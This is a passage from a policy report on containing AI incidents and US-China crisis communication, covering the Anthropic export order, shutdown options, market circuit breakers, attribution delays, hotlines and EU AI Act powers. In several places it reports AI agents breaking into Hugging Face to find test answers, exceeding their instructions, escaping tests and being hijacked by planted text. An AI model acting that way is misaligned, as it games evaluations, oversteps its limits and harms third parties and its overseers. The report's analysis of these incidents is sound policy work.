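The order was an "is-informed letter", a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce had often sent such letters about computer chips, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter covered every foreign national in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

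The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on goods and technology that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Both grounds were doubtful. Mayer Brown knows of no earlier case in which Commerce treated a model itself as a controlled item. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

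The shutdown was impressively fast. The order came three days after the release, and Anthropic cut off access within seven hours of receiving it (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). A shutdown this fast would have left time for diplomacy in the earlier hypothetical intrusion, where a foreign government was ready to retaliate after ten days. It would have been far too slow for an exchange of fire that lasts minutes.

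The letter restricted only foreigners, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). If it could have, Americans could have kept using the model for any purpose. A ban on foreign access could also fail to stop an accident. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an American company's own test, which such a ban would probably not have required the company to stop.

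The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from the organisations using it to defend their systems. Some operators of critical American infrastructure waited two weeks to get it back. Allied countries received no general exemption. A government that used the same method in a real crisis could weaken its own defenders and surprise its allies.

It is hard to say whether the danger justified the government's order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) calls the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known. The company later reported that every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, and the government published neither its order nor its evidence. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the law to set out a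 transparent process. Without such a process, an urgent order can look like a political attack. Just Security notes speculation that the administration was targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk in February. Developers who suspect a political motive are more likely to challenge an order in court than to comply the same evening.

### Other ways to stop an incident

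Cutting off an AI system's computing power does not require the developer's cooperation. Gruetzemacher proposes that authorities shut down specific computing clusters or cloud regions, since no AI system can run without hardware. But someone first has to find the right machines. After OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents, it took nine days to find the last related model on its own systems. A cloud provider that couldn't tell which customer was responsible might have to switch off an entire region, and hospitals and banks would lose the computers they rent there. Even then, a system that had copied itself to ordinary people's devices might survive.

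Governments already isolate networks, mostly their own. In early 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies about two days to disconnect a vulnerable Ivanti remote-access product. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions took many of its online services down even faster in November 2026, a disruption a ministry can tolerate for a few days. Two days would be too slow against automated attackers, who use stolen passwords an average of eight minutes after the initial infection, according to the security company Elastic. CISA therefore urges organisations to decide in advance who is authorised to contain an attack.

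A wider shutdown is much harder to justify. Gruetzemacher reports that RAND's work on technical options describes a complete global shutdown of the internet as particularly difficult, although a partial one could still slow a system down. Officials who cut a country's connections may also lose some of the links they need to explain themselves to a rival, and the rival may read the sudden silence as preparation for war.

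Armed forces can recall autonomous weapons only if they have a communications link to them. They want drones that keep working when an enemy jams the radio, but a drone that can fight without a link can also miss an order to return. An enemy who learned to forge the recall signal could also disarm a whole fleet. Designers can build in limits that need no signal. A Pentagon directive of January 2023 required autonomous weapons to finish an engagement within a set time and area or, if they could not, to stop or ask an operator. Such limits would end a drone's patrol after an error but would not bring back a missile it had already fired.

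Human approval is the easiest safeguard to put in place and also the easiest to overrate. It works only on actions that a system submits for approval, and the agents that broke into other people's computers in 2026 did not seek it. When a system does submit its actions, automation bias and the number of requests can make approval a formality, as the pace of strikes on Iran suggests. Approval is most useful for rare, serious decisions that can wait a few minutes. For example, requiring an official to approve any counterattack on a foreign network would slow a government's own escalation, even if it did nothing to stop the original incident.

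### Downloadable models and foreign servers

None of these measures works well against a model that anyone can download. A government can order the developer to remove the original, but once thousands of people have copies, those copies keep running, with no account to close or central log to search. The tools that turn a model into an automated hacker are just as easy to get. PentAGI and HexStrike, two of the tools that CISA named in its November alert, are open source, so if one company suspended its model, attackers would probably plug in another.

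The June suspension shows the problem with foreign developers. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. If so, the order removed an American product but left in place a foreign one with the disputed ability. The order may still have made sense if officials feared that users would go on to unlock Mythos 5's much greater abilities, though Anthropic says this did not happen.

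A government that wants to stop an AI agent running on a foreign server has no authority over the data centre, even when everyone can identify the machine. It must ask the government that does. Parties to the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, keep a contact point open day and night for urgent requests. China and Russia are not parties, so this route is unavailable in the cases most likely to lead to a confrontation.

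A government that gets no answer could break into the server and stop the agent. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that containing a system spread across the world will require either coordination between countries or violations of their sovereignty. Violating sovereignty could easily start the conflict that containment is supposed to prevent. Suppose an agent from an American company is running on rented computers in China and attacking a bank in Japan. Beijing would correctly see an American operation to disable it as an intrusion by the US military or intelligence services. An incident that could have remained an embarrassment to a company would then involve a deliberate act by the US government.

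For downloadable models, governments have to rely mostly on making targets harder to attack and quicker to repair. Gruetzemacher argues for spending on resilience because leaders will order a shutdown more readily if they know the country can survive it. Resilience also helps in a dispute between states, because a victim whose services return within an hour has less reason to retaliate before it knows who was responsible.

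### When an automatic pause works

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell almost 1,000 points, much of it within minutes, and soon recovered most of the loss. The two federal market regulators traced the crash to a large investor's program for selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program tied its selling pace to trading volume and ignored the price. High-speed traders then passed contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster, although nobody had intended a crash.

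At 2.45 pm, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped trading in those futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover. Many individual shares had no comparable pause and kept falling. A few sold for a cent, and the exchanges later cancelled the trades at the most extreme prices. Regulators then introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares that moved by more than 10% in five minutes. They also lowered the threshold for halting the entire market to a fall of 7%. Market-wide halts were triggered four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and trading resumed in an orderly way.

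Pauses can also make things worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. The rule closed the market twice in its first four days, and the authorities then dropped it. A good pause has to be long enough for people to think, without giving them a reason to act before it begins.

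The American trading pauses worked because of how a stock market is organised. Everyone sees the same price, so there is an obvious trigger. The exchange can stop all traders at once, so nobody loses money by stopping first, and it can cancel bad trades. Rival militaries have no shared measure by which both sides could see that their drones have begun to react to each other, and no authority that can halt both fleets at once. A navy that pauses alone may lose ships to one that doesn't, and those losses can't be reversed.

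The other circuit breakers that Gruetzemacher cites, in nuclear reactors and electricity grids, also work inside systems whose operators have the authority to stop them. Under the framework, a compromised breaker should leave the system disconnected. This is good advice for a data centre, but much less clearly so for an air-defence battery, because switching it off could leave a city exposed.

One side can still end a chain reaction between two automated forces alone, because the reaction continues only while both keep reacting. If designers had programmed the jammed drone in the earlier strait example to withdraw and call an operator, it would not have fired, whatever the other side's software did. However, a force that programmed its drones this way would lose its view of the strait, or sometimes a drone. Commanders can reasonably accept such losses for a patrol aircraft, but they are unlikely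 to accept them for the last defence of a warship, where a pause would matter most.

### What exercises have tested

In June 2024, CISA ran the US government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts from agencies and companies spent four hours at a Microsoft site in Virginia talking through an attack on an AI system. A second exercise followed in San Francisco that September, with about 150 participants, some from foreign governments. CISA drew on both exercises to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and agencies can share information about such incidents.

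That was a useful but modest result. The playbook is voluntary and does not say who may order a model taken offline. CISA's public accounts mostly describe who attended and what they discussed, not which steps failed, so outsiders cannot tell whether a later exercise fixed those failures.

In RAND's *Infinite Potential* games, players act as the National Security Council, which tests how top officials might make decisions. In the *Robot Insurgency* scenario, they face a destructive cyberattack without knowing who or what is behind it, and the response they favour depends heavily on attribution. This supports the idea that not knowing the culprit is itself a danger. But players receive a prepared briefing, so the game cannot show a failure like the one in the Medicare case, where the warning was slow to reach ministers.

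Britain has a system that could check fixes over time. Its National Capabilities Assessment covered 23 emergency response capabilities in 2026, and for the first time a separate team tried to find weaknesses in the results. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the assessment lacks a set of AI scenarios. Experience with pandemics suggests that follow-up matters at least as much as the exercise. In 2016 the British government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, which exposed serious weaknesses. By June 2020 the government had not completed most of the exercise's recommendations.

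## Can rival states tell an accident from an attack in time?

Rival states can rarely prove within hours whether a cyberattack was an accident, and AI agents will probably make this harder. In past false alarms, states avoided war mainly because somebody doubted the data, had time to check it or chose not to retaliate. Hotlines played little part. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. By late November neither had publicly confirmed that it was working, or said who would staff it or what would trigger a warning.

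### Why AI agents are hard to trace

Investigators attribute an ordinary cyberattack by looking for the machines it came from, then the people using them, then any government those people work for. Human hackers give themselves away by reusing code and servers, keeping office hours and making mistakes. An AI agent can work around the clock, write new code for each target and run on rented computers. Even if investigators recognise the model, thousands of customers may be using it.

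Investigators must also find out whether the agent did what its operator wanted. Suppose an electricity company finds that an agent from a rival country has been copying files from its control network. An intelligence service may have ordered the intrusion, or the agent may have malfunctioned and entered the wrong network. It may have exceeded its instructions, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face to look for test answers. An outsider could also have hijacked it with text planted on a website. The company would see the same logins and copied files in every case.

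| What happened | Evidence that would settle it | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A government ordered it | Orders, payments, a pattern of similar targets | That government, and perhaps foreign spies |
| The agent malfunctioned | Software versions and error logs | The developer or operator |
| The agent exceeded its instructions | The task it received and a record of its steps | The developer or operator |
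| An outsider hijacked it | The planted text or stolen password | The operator, and the hijacker |

The victim has almost none of this evidence. OpenAI and Hugging Face, two American companies on good terms, were willing to compare records. A Chinese ministry and an American intelligence agency would be much less willing. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution warns that a country under attack might struggle to tell whether its rival had ordered the action. Some Chinese experts share this concern. A text on the website of Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that mutual distrust makes it easy to mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation.

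### How long public attribution has taken

Governments have taken between three days and almost eight months to blame another state publicly for major cyberattacks.

| Attack | Began or became public | Public accusation | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | 24 November 2014 | US blames North Korea, 19 December 2014 | 25 |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | US blames North Korea, 19 December 2017 | 221 |
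| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | UK and US blame Russia, 15 February 2018 | 233 |
| SolarWinds | 13 December 2020 | US blames Russia's foreign intelligence service, 15 April 2021 | 123 |
| Ukrainian banks and defence ministry | 15 February 2022 | US and UK blame Russian military intelligence, 18 February 2022 | 3 |
| Viasat satellite network | 24 February 2022 | EU, UK and US blame Russia, 10 May 2022 | 75 |

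In the earlier hypothetical intrusion, the foreign government was ready to retaliate after ten days. Only the accusation over the Ukrainian banks came that quickly. Russia was massing troops on Ukraine's border at the time, and American officials said they had seen machines linked to Russian military intelligence sending large volumes of traffic to Ukrainian addresses. Attribution can be fast when intelligence services are already watching the culprit, but they are less likely to be watching a company's test agent.

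Investigators needed less time than these delays suggest. Governments often reach a private conclusion sooner, then spend weeks agreeing a statement with allies, protecting their sources and preparing sanctions. In the SolarWinds case, American agencies said after 23 days that the hackers were probably Russian, 100 days before the formal accusation. Victims can also accuse sooner than their allies do. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for NotPetya within days.

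Attributing an attack quickly increases the risk of blaming the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into American military computers. Some of the traffic came through the Persian Gulf, and officials suspected Iraq. Within weeks, investigators had traced the attack to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them. Attackers can also plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained code that pointed to North Korea, but the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

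### What stopped earlier false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air-defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a simulation had got into the live warning system. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not on board. Officers checked the satellites and radars that should have detected the missiles, found no sign of an attack, and ended the alert after about six minutes.

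On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He reported a malfunction, although he later said he had been far from certain. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for launches.

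On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile without a live warhead into Pakistan. It flew for less than seven minutes, landed about 124 kilometres inside the country and killed nobody. Pakistan announced the incident the next day, but India did not publicly admit the accident until 11 March. India initially blamed a technical malfunction, but later dismissed three air force officers for breaking procedure. Bloomberg reported at the time that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile, but held back because its first assessment suggested that something had gone wrong.

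Nobody is known to have used a hotline during any of these incidents. In 1979 the alert ended before there was much to discuss. In 1983 the Americans did not know there was anything to explain. In 2022 India and Pakistan had a hotline between senior army officers, but according to Bloomberg, India did not use it to tell Pakistan about the missile.

The officers in 1979 and 1983 could compare the alarm with an independent source. An AI system that combined satellite and radar data into a single probability might hide the disagreement between sources that made the officers doubt the alarm. The victim of a cyber intrusion may have no second source, and the attacker may have altered the victim's logs. In 2022, Pakistan's restraint mattered most, and Pakistan lost little by waiting because the missile did little damage. Waiting would be much harder for a government whose power grid had failed.

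These three cases may also make restraint look more reliable than it is. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board. Iranian commanders said the operator mistook the aircraft for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors and had about ten seconds to decide whether to fire.

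### Hotlines depend on someone answering

Hotlines can help when a government explains an action before its rival has to guess its purpose. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and first used it in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* by mistake, President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet leadership over the hotline that American aircraft were flying to the area only to investigate. Without that message, Moscow might have thought the United States was joining the war. The Soviet navy could also watch the aircraft to check his claim.

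China has often cut off military contacts when it was angry with the United States. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China announced that it was cancelling three sets of military talks. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended the military hotline, but China's announcement did not mention it. Either way, the two armed forces had far less contact. They agreed in November 2023 to restore contact, though UA.News notes that it remained limited.

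The United States and China had a working telephone line in February 2023, but it did not help them talk after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February. The Pentagon asked for a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University cites the refusal as a reason to doubt the hotline's value, The Straits Times reports. She argues that junior Chinese officers cannot act on their own initiative and nobody wants to speak to the Americans until the top leadership has agreed on a response, which may take days. If she is right, Chinese leaders could reduce the delay by approving some replies in advance, such as "we have received your message and are investigating". Advance approval would not help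 if the leaders were refusing calls as a way to punish the United States.

Military contacts were better in late 2026. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces after the September summit in Washington. Their Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group, made up of defence officials, then met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. UA.News, relaying the *South China Morning Post*, calls this the group's first meeting, whereas Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, calls it the fourth. It was almost certainly the fourth, because the group had already met in October 2020. UA.News also describes the meeting as the first since the memorandum was announced, which probably explains the confusion.

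The officials discussed how to exchange information quickly, but the Pentagon gave no details of any agreement. Neither side's published account of the meeting mentions AI. From 18 to 20 November, naval and air officers met separately in Shanghai to review the rules for encounters at sea and in the air. These meetings show that the armed forces were talking again in calm conditions, but they are weaker evidence that China would answer a call after another balloon incident.

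### The September 2026 agreement

American officials proposed the AI talks when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, shortly before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. They wanted a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security, according to Lonergan (2026) in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*. After the summit, each government published its own text on the result, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

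| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | "Established" | Agreed "on the establishment" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

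The two texts are very similar, but the White House also said the leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name, while the Chinese text kept the usual term. More importantly, it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump had also lowered expectations before the summit by writing that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (AFP, 2026, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*).

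The dialogue has had at least one session. China's commerce ministry said Bessent and He set it up within their existing trade talks and held the first session during the consultations of 20 to 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The ministry expected the next session before the end of November.

Describing American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to discuss how to test advanced models before release and how to keep people in charge of the technology. He also said they had agreed to establish a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)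 says the dialogue "will create" this channel, so it was apparently not yet working.

### What followed the Shenzhen meetings

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control. The Chinese account does not mention the incident channel or a new session of the dialogue. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the wider U.S.-China relationship, but China's foreign ministry gave no details or timetable, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

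On the same day, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. The talks could still be useful if the three governments used them to discuss AI in early-warning systems.

Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in two ways: that people should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. The first version would cover a drone's decision to jam another drone, but the second probably would not. Neither version appears in any written statement released after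 the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Unless the two governments put the agreement in writing, each can interpret it differently.

The public evidence therefore leaves the main questions about the channel unanswered:

- **Operation:** Neither government has announced that the channel works or that anyone has used it.
- **Staff:** He and Bessent lead the dialogue, but neither side has said which officials would send or receive alerts.
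- **Triggers:** There is no public definition of an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether it would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.
- **Response:** EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the public statements do not specify what either side should do after an alert.
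- **Second session:** The two leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but neither government has published an account of a separate November session of the dialogue.

The governments may have settled some of these points in private, and they have reasons to keep contact details secret. But they have little reason to hide a general definition of an incident, since companies and agencies would need it to know what to report to the officials who run the channel.

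One advantage of using trade officials is that Bessent can reach the president quickly. He is the lead American official on relations with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But neither the Treasury nor a Chinese vice premier who handles trade has control over the military units or company records that would explain an incident. The channel could also become leverage in trade disputes. The countries' trade truce was due to expire in January, and a new American rule tightened limits on China's access to AI chips on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

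The AI talks between the United States and China in Geneva in May 2024 struggled because the United States sent mainly technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks largely as a way to stabilise relations, whereas the Americans wanted to manage specific risks. The talks did not survive the change of American president, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes mainly to how the American side had staffed them. The new dialogue would be less fragile if permanent officials ran it day to day.

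### The case for modest measures

Lonergan proposes judging the dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that rivals take to be less secretive and communicate better. They should then be judged by whether they reduce the risk of inadvertent or accidental escalation. She argues that it would be a mistake to judge them as arms control, because they don't limit either country's AI and include no enforcement or inspections.

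This is a sensible standard, and both governments have reason to accept it. Each wants the military advantages of AI but worries about losing control of a crisis. Lonergan notes that China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts. A modest agreement is also more realistic than an AI arms control treaty, which Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted in The Straits Times, considers very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

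The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 was a modest measure that made dangerous encounters between American and Soviet forces less common. Their ships and aircraft had been harassing each other at close range, and some had collided. The agreement required ships to keep clear of each other's formations, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side, but it did not limit the size of either navy. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review what had gone wrong. Dangerous encounters did not stop entirely, and in 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped American warships in the Black Sea.

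The agreement suited the problem because captains could see each other's ships and were under military command. Rival governments cannot watch each other's AI agents, and private companies run many of those agents. The agreement's annual review would be easier to copy. If Chinese and American experts met regularly to discuss past incidents, including minor ones, each side would learn how the other investigates and whom to call.

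A US–Soviet agreement of 1971 is a closer model for an incident channel. It required each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. It also covered unidentified objects detected by missile-warning systems and interference with those systems. The agreement specified what counted as an incident, so officials did not have to decide during a crisis. The 2026 texts give no such guidance.

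Joe Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Before the September summit, Asia Society called it the only concrete AI understanding between the two countries. It gives later negotiators agreed language to build on, but it does not cover the warnings and recommendations that leaders rely on when they decide. If an AI early-warning system wrongly reported an attack and a president then ordered retaliation, both governments could still claim to have kept their word. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to The Straits Times.

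### Red lines, human control and a military hotline

Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University have proposed more specific rules. Both took part in talks between American and Chinese experts that Brookings and Tsinghua University have organised since 2019. Neither government has publicly endorsed their proposals.

Sisson wants only humans to be allowed to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes two red lines: AI must not decide on its own to use nuclear weapons, and it must not autonomously attack nuclear command systems. He also wants infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare to be protected.

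A red line could help by defining what both sides must report. If the two governments listed the networks that no agent may enter, each would have to warn the other as soon as it found one of its agents in a listed network. That rule would be much easier to apply than one requiring them to report any "serious incident". Naming an obscure military network would reveal to the rival that it matters, but the governments could avoid this by listing categories, such as nuclear command systems and hospitals, instead of individual networks. A red line can't stop an agent that exceeds its instructions, because nobody decided to cross it, and the victim can't tell from the crossing alone whether a human ordered it.

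Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words for different levels of autonomy. Bessent's two accounts of the Shenzhen agreement illustrate the problem. One armed force might require a person to approve every strike, another might let a commander approve a list of a thousand targets, and a third might let a commander switch on a system that chooses its own targets. All three could claim that a human was involved. A useful definition would specify what the person must know, how long they have to decide and whether they can stop the action after it starts.

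Jiang's third proposal is a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, such as a clash between the two countries' automated cyber defences. A caller could say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

Jiang himself warns that such a clash could escalate too quickly for people to intervene, so a hotline would do little to stop the first exchange. It would help most in the hours afterwards, when governments decide whether to retaliate. It would also have to connect the right people. China's foreign ministry handles AI through its arms control department, while the United States divides the work among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. A message to Bessent might reach the president quickly but take longer to reach the officer who could switch off the cyber defence.

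### Would a rival believe the warning?

A state that ordered an attack could call it an accident. An example with invented figures shows why the rest of the message matters. Suppose officials find an intrusion and at first think it equally likely that their rival ordered it or that it was an accident.

| What the victim receives | How often this follows an accident | How often this follows an ordered attack | Chance that the rival ordered it |
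|---|---|---|---|
| A message with logs, and the activity stops | 60% | 5% | 8% |
| A message without evidence | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Silence | 10% | 70% | 88% |

Because the two explanations start out equally likely, the last column is the figure for ordered attacks divided by the sum of the two figures. With logs, for example, this is 5 ÷ (5 + 60), or about 8%. A message without evidence barely changes the victim's mind, because attackers send it almost as often as innocent governments do. Logs help much more, because an attacker would find it harder to produce convincing ones and would not want to stop. But logs are not proof, since some of the agent transcripts that investigators examined after the Hugging Face attack were fakes.

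Silence is the most dangerous result in this example. If both governments expect prompt warnings, a missing one looks like evidence of guilt, even if the other government does not know what happened. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese bank instead of Hugging Face, the White House could not have warned Beijing during the nine days that OpenAI needed to trace the attack. The victim can reduce this danger by using the channel to ask questions, since the other government could then at least reply that it is checking with its companies.

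The balloon affair shows that a government may also ignore a call. Regular use would make this less likely. Washington and Moscow tested their hotline every hour, so they would quickly have noticed a failure to reply. Washington and Beijing could also agree that a duty officer must acknowledge every message within a fixed time, without having to comment on it. A Tsinghua scholar quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue* recommends joint or parallel exercises based on AI incidents, which would give officials practice before a real crisis. None of this would force an angry leadership to talk, but a written message, unlike an unanswered telephone call, can still inform leaders who refuse to reply.

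A warning can also reveal secrets. To explain how an agent escaped, a government might have to describe a weakness in its systems or disclose that it was testing a cyberweapon. The rival could learn from detailed logs how to repeat the attack. The victim also takes a risk by asking about an intrusion, because a rival that ordered the attack would learn that it had been detected and could then hide its tracks.

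This objection applies strongly to sharing full technical records, but much less to a short first message. A government could identify the affected network and the start time, say that it had not ordered the activity, and promise to stop it by a certain hour. The victim could check the last point for itself, as Moscow could in 1967. According to EconoTimes, Chan suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that do not reveal sensitive details. If the victim needed more evidence, the governments could ask experts trusted by both sides to examine the logs in private.

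## What can the EU, NATO and the United Nations detect or contain?

The European Union (EU) can demand information from AI companies and order a model off its market, which neither NATO nor the United Nations (UN) can do. NATO is better at organising a joint military response among allies, and the UN gives hostile governments a place to talk. All three depend on companies or member governments to report most incidents, and none can quickly stop an AI agent running in a country that refuses to help.

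| Power | EU | NATO | UN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain information | Can request documents from model developers and inspect their models | Monitors its own networks; otherwise relies on what allies share | Relies mostly on what governments and companies volunteer |
| Assess it | AI Office for models; EU and national cyber agencies for attacks | NATO staff analyse it; each ally decides whom to blame | Scientific Panel for research on civilian AI; no standing investigators for AI incidents |
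| Order action | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | Commanders direct the forces that allies assign to them | Security Council can bind all members unless a permanent member vetoes |
| Coordinate members | Cyber-crisis plan; political crisis arrangements | Consultation among allies; collective defence | Council meetings, mediation and a directory of cyber contacts |

### The EU's powers over AI models

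The Commission's AI Office has enforced the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must address large-scale risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself if the documents aren't enough, and interview a company's staff. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. A company with poor safeguards risks a fine of €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

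The office first used these powers in late August, when it sent two sets of requests for information. In one, it asked leading developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models in use. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

It is unclear whether the companies had to answer. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding and dates them to 29 August. But Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August and says they were titled "Simple request for information". His account is probably more accurate, because he represents model developers and saw the process first-hand, and 29 August was a Saturday. The Commission distinguishes simple requests from requests made by formal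 decision. For AI systems that the office supervises, a company may ignore a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests about their agents' break-ins, but nobody has said publicly which kind, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. By mid-October the Commission had not found a breach of the Act or punished anyone.

The Commission did not detect those break-ins itself. Officials said in July that both companies had told them before going public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express. The Commission therefore heard only about what the companies had already found.

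The office is trying to become less dependent on developers. It has opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Earlier in 2026, it had to wait for developers to offer access. OpenAI did so for one new model, while Anthropic was still under pressure to give EU institutions access to Claude Mythos, IAPP reported. These changes should help the office judge what a model can do, but they won't show what a company's agents have recently done.

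Staff numbers also limit what the office can do. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, and Fortune (2026) reported that it was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Even the larger team could check only a small sample of the test records that one company, OpenAI, is reviewing.

### Does the AI Act reach a test that goes wrong?

The EU AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reports that experts therefore doubt that the Act covers the 2026 break-ins, while a Commission official argues that it can apply if a model escapes a test and affects the EU market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) is closer to the official's view and warns companies that the Act may still cover models they never release. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*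 (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

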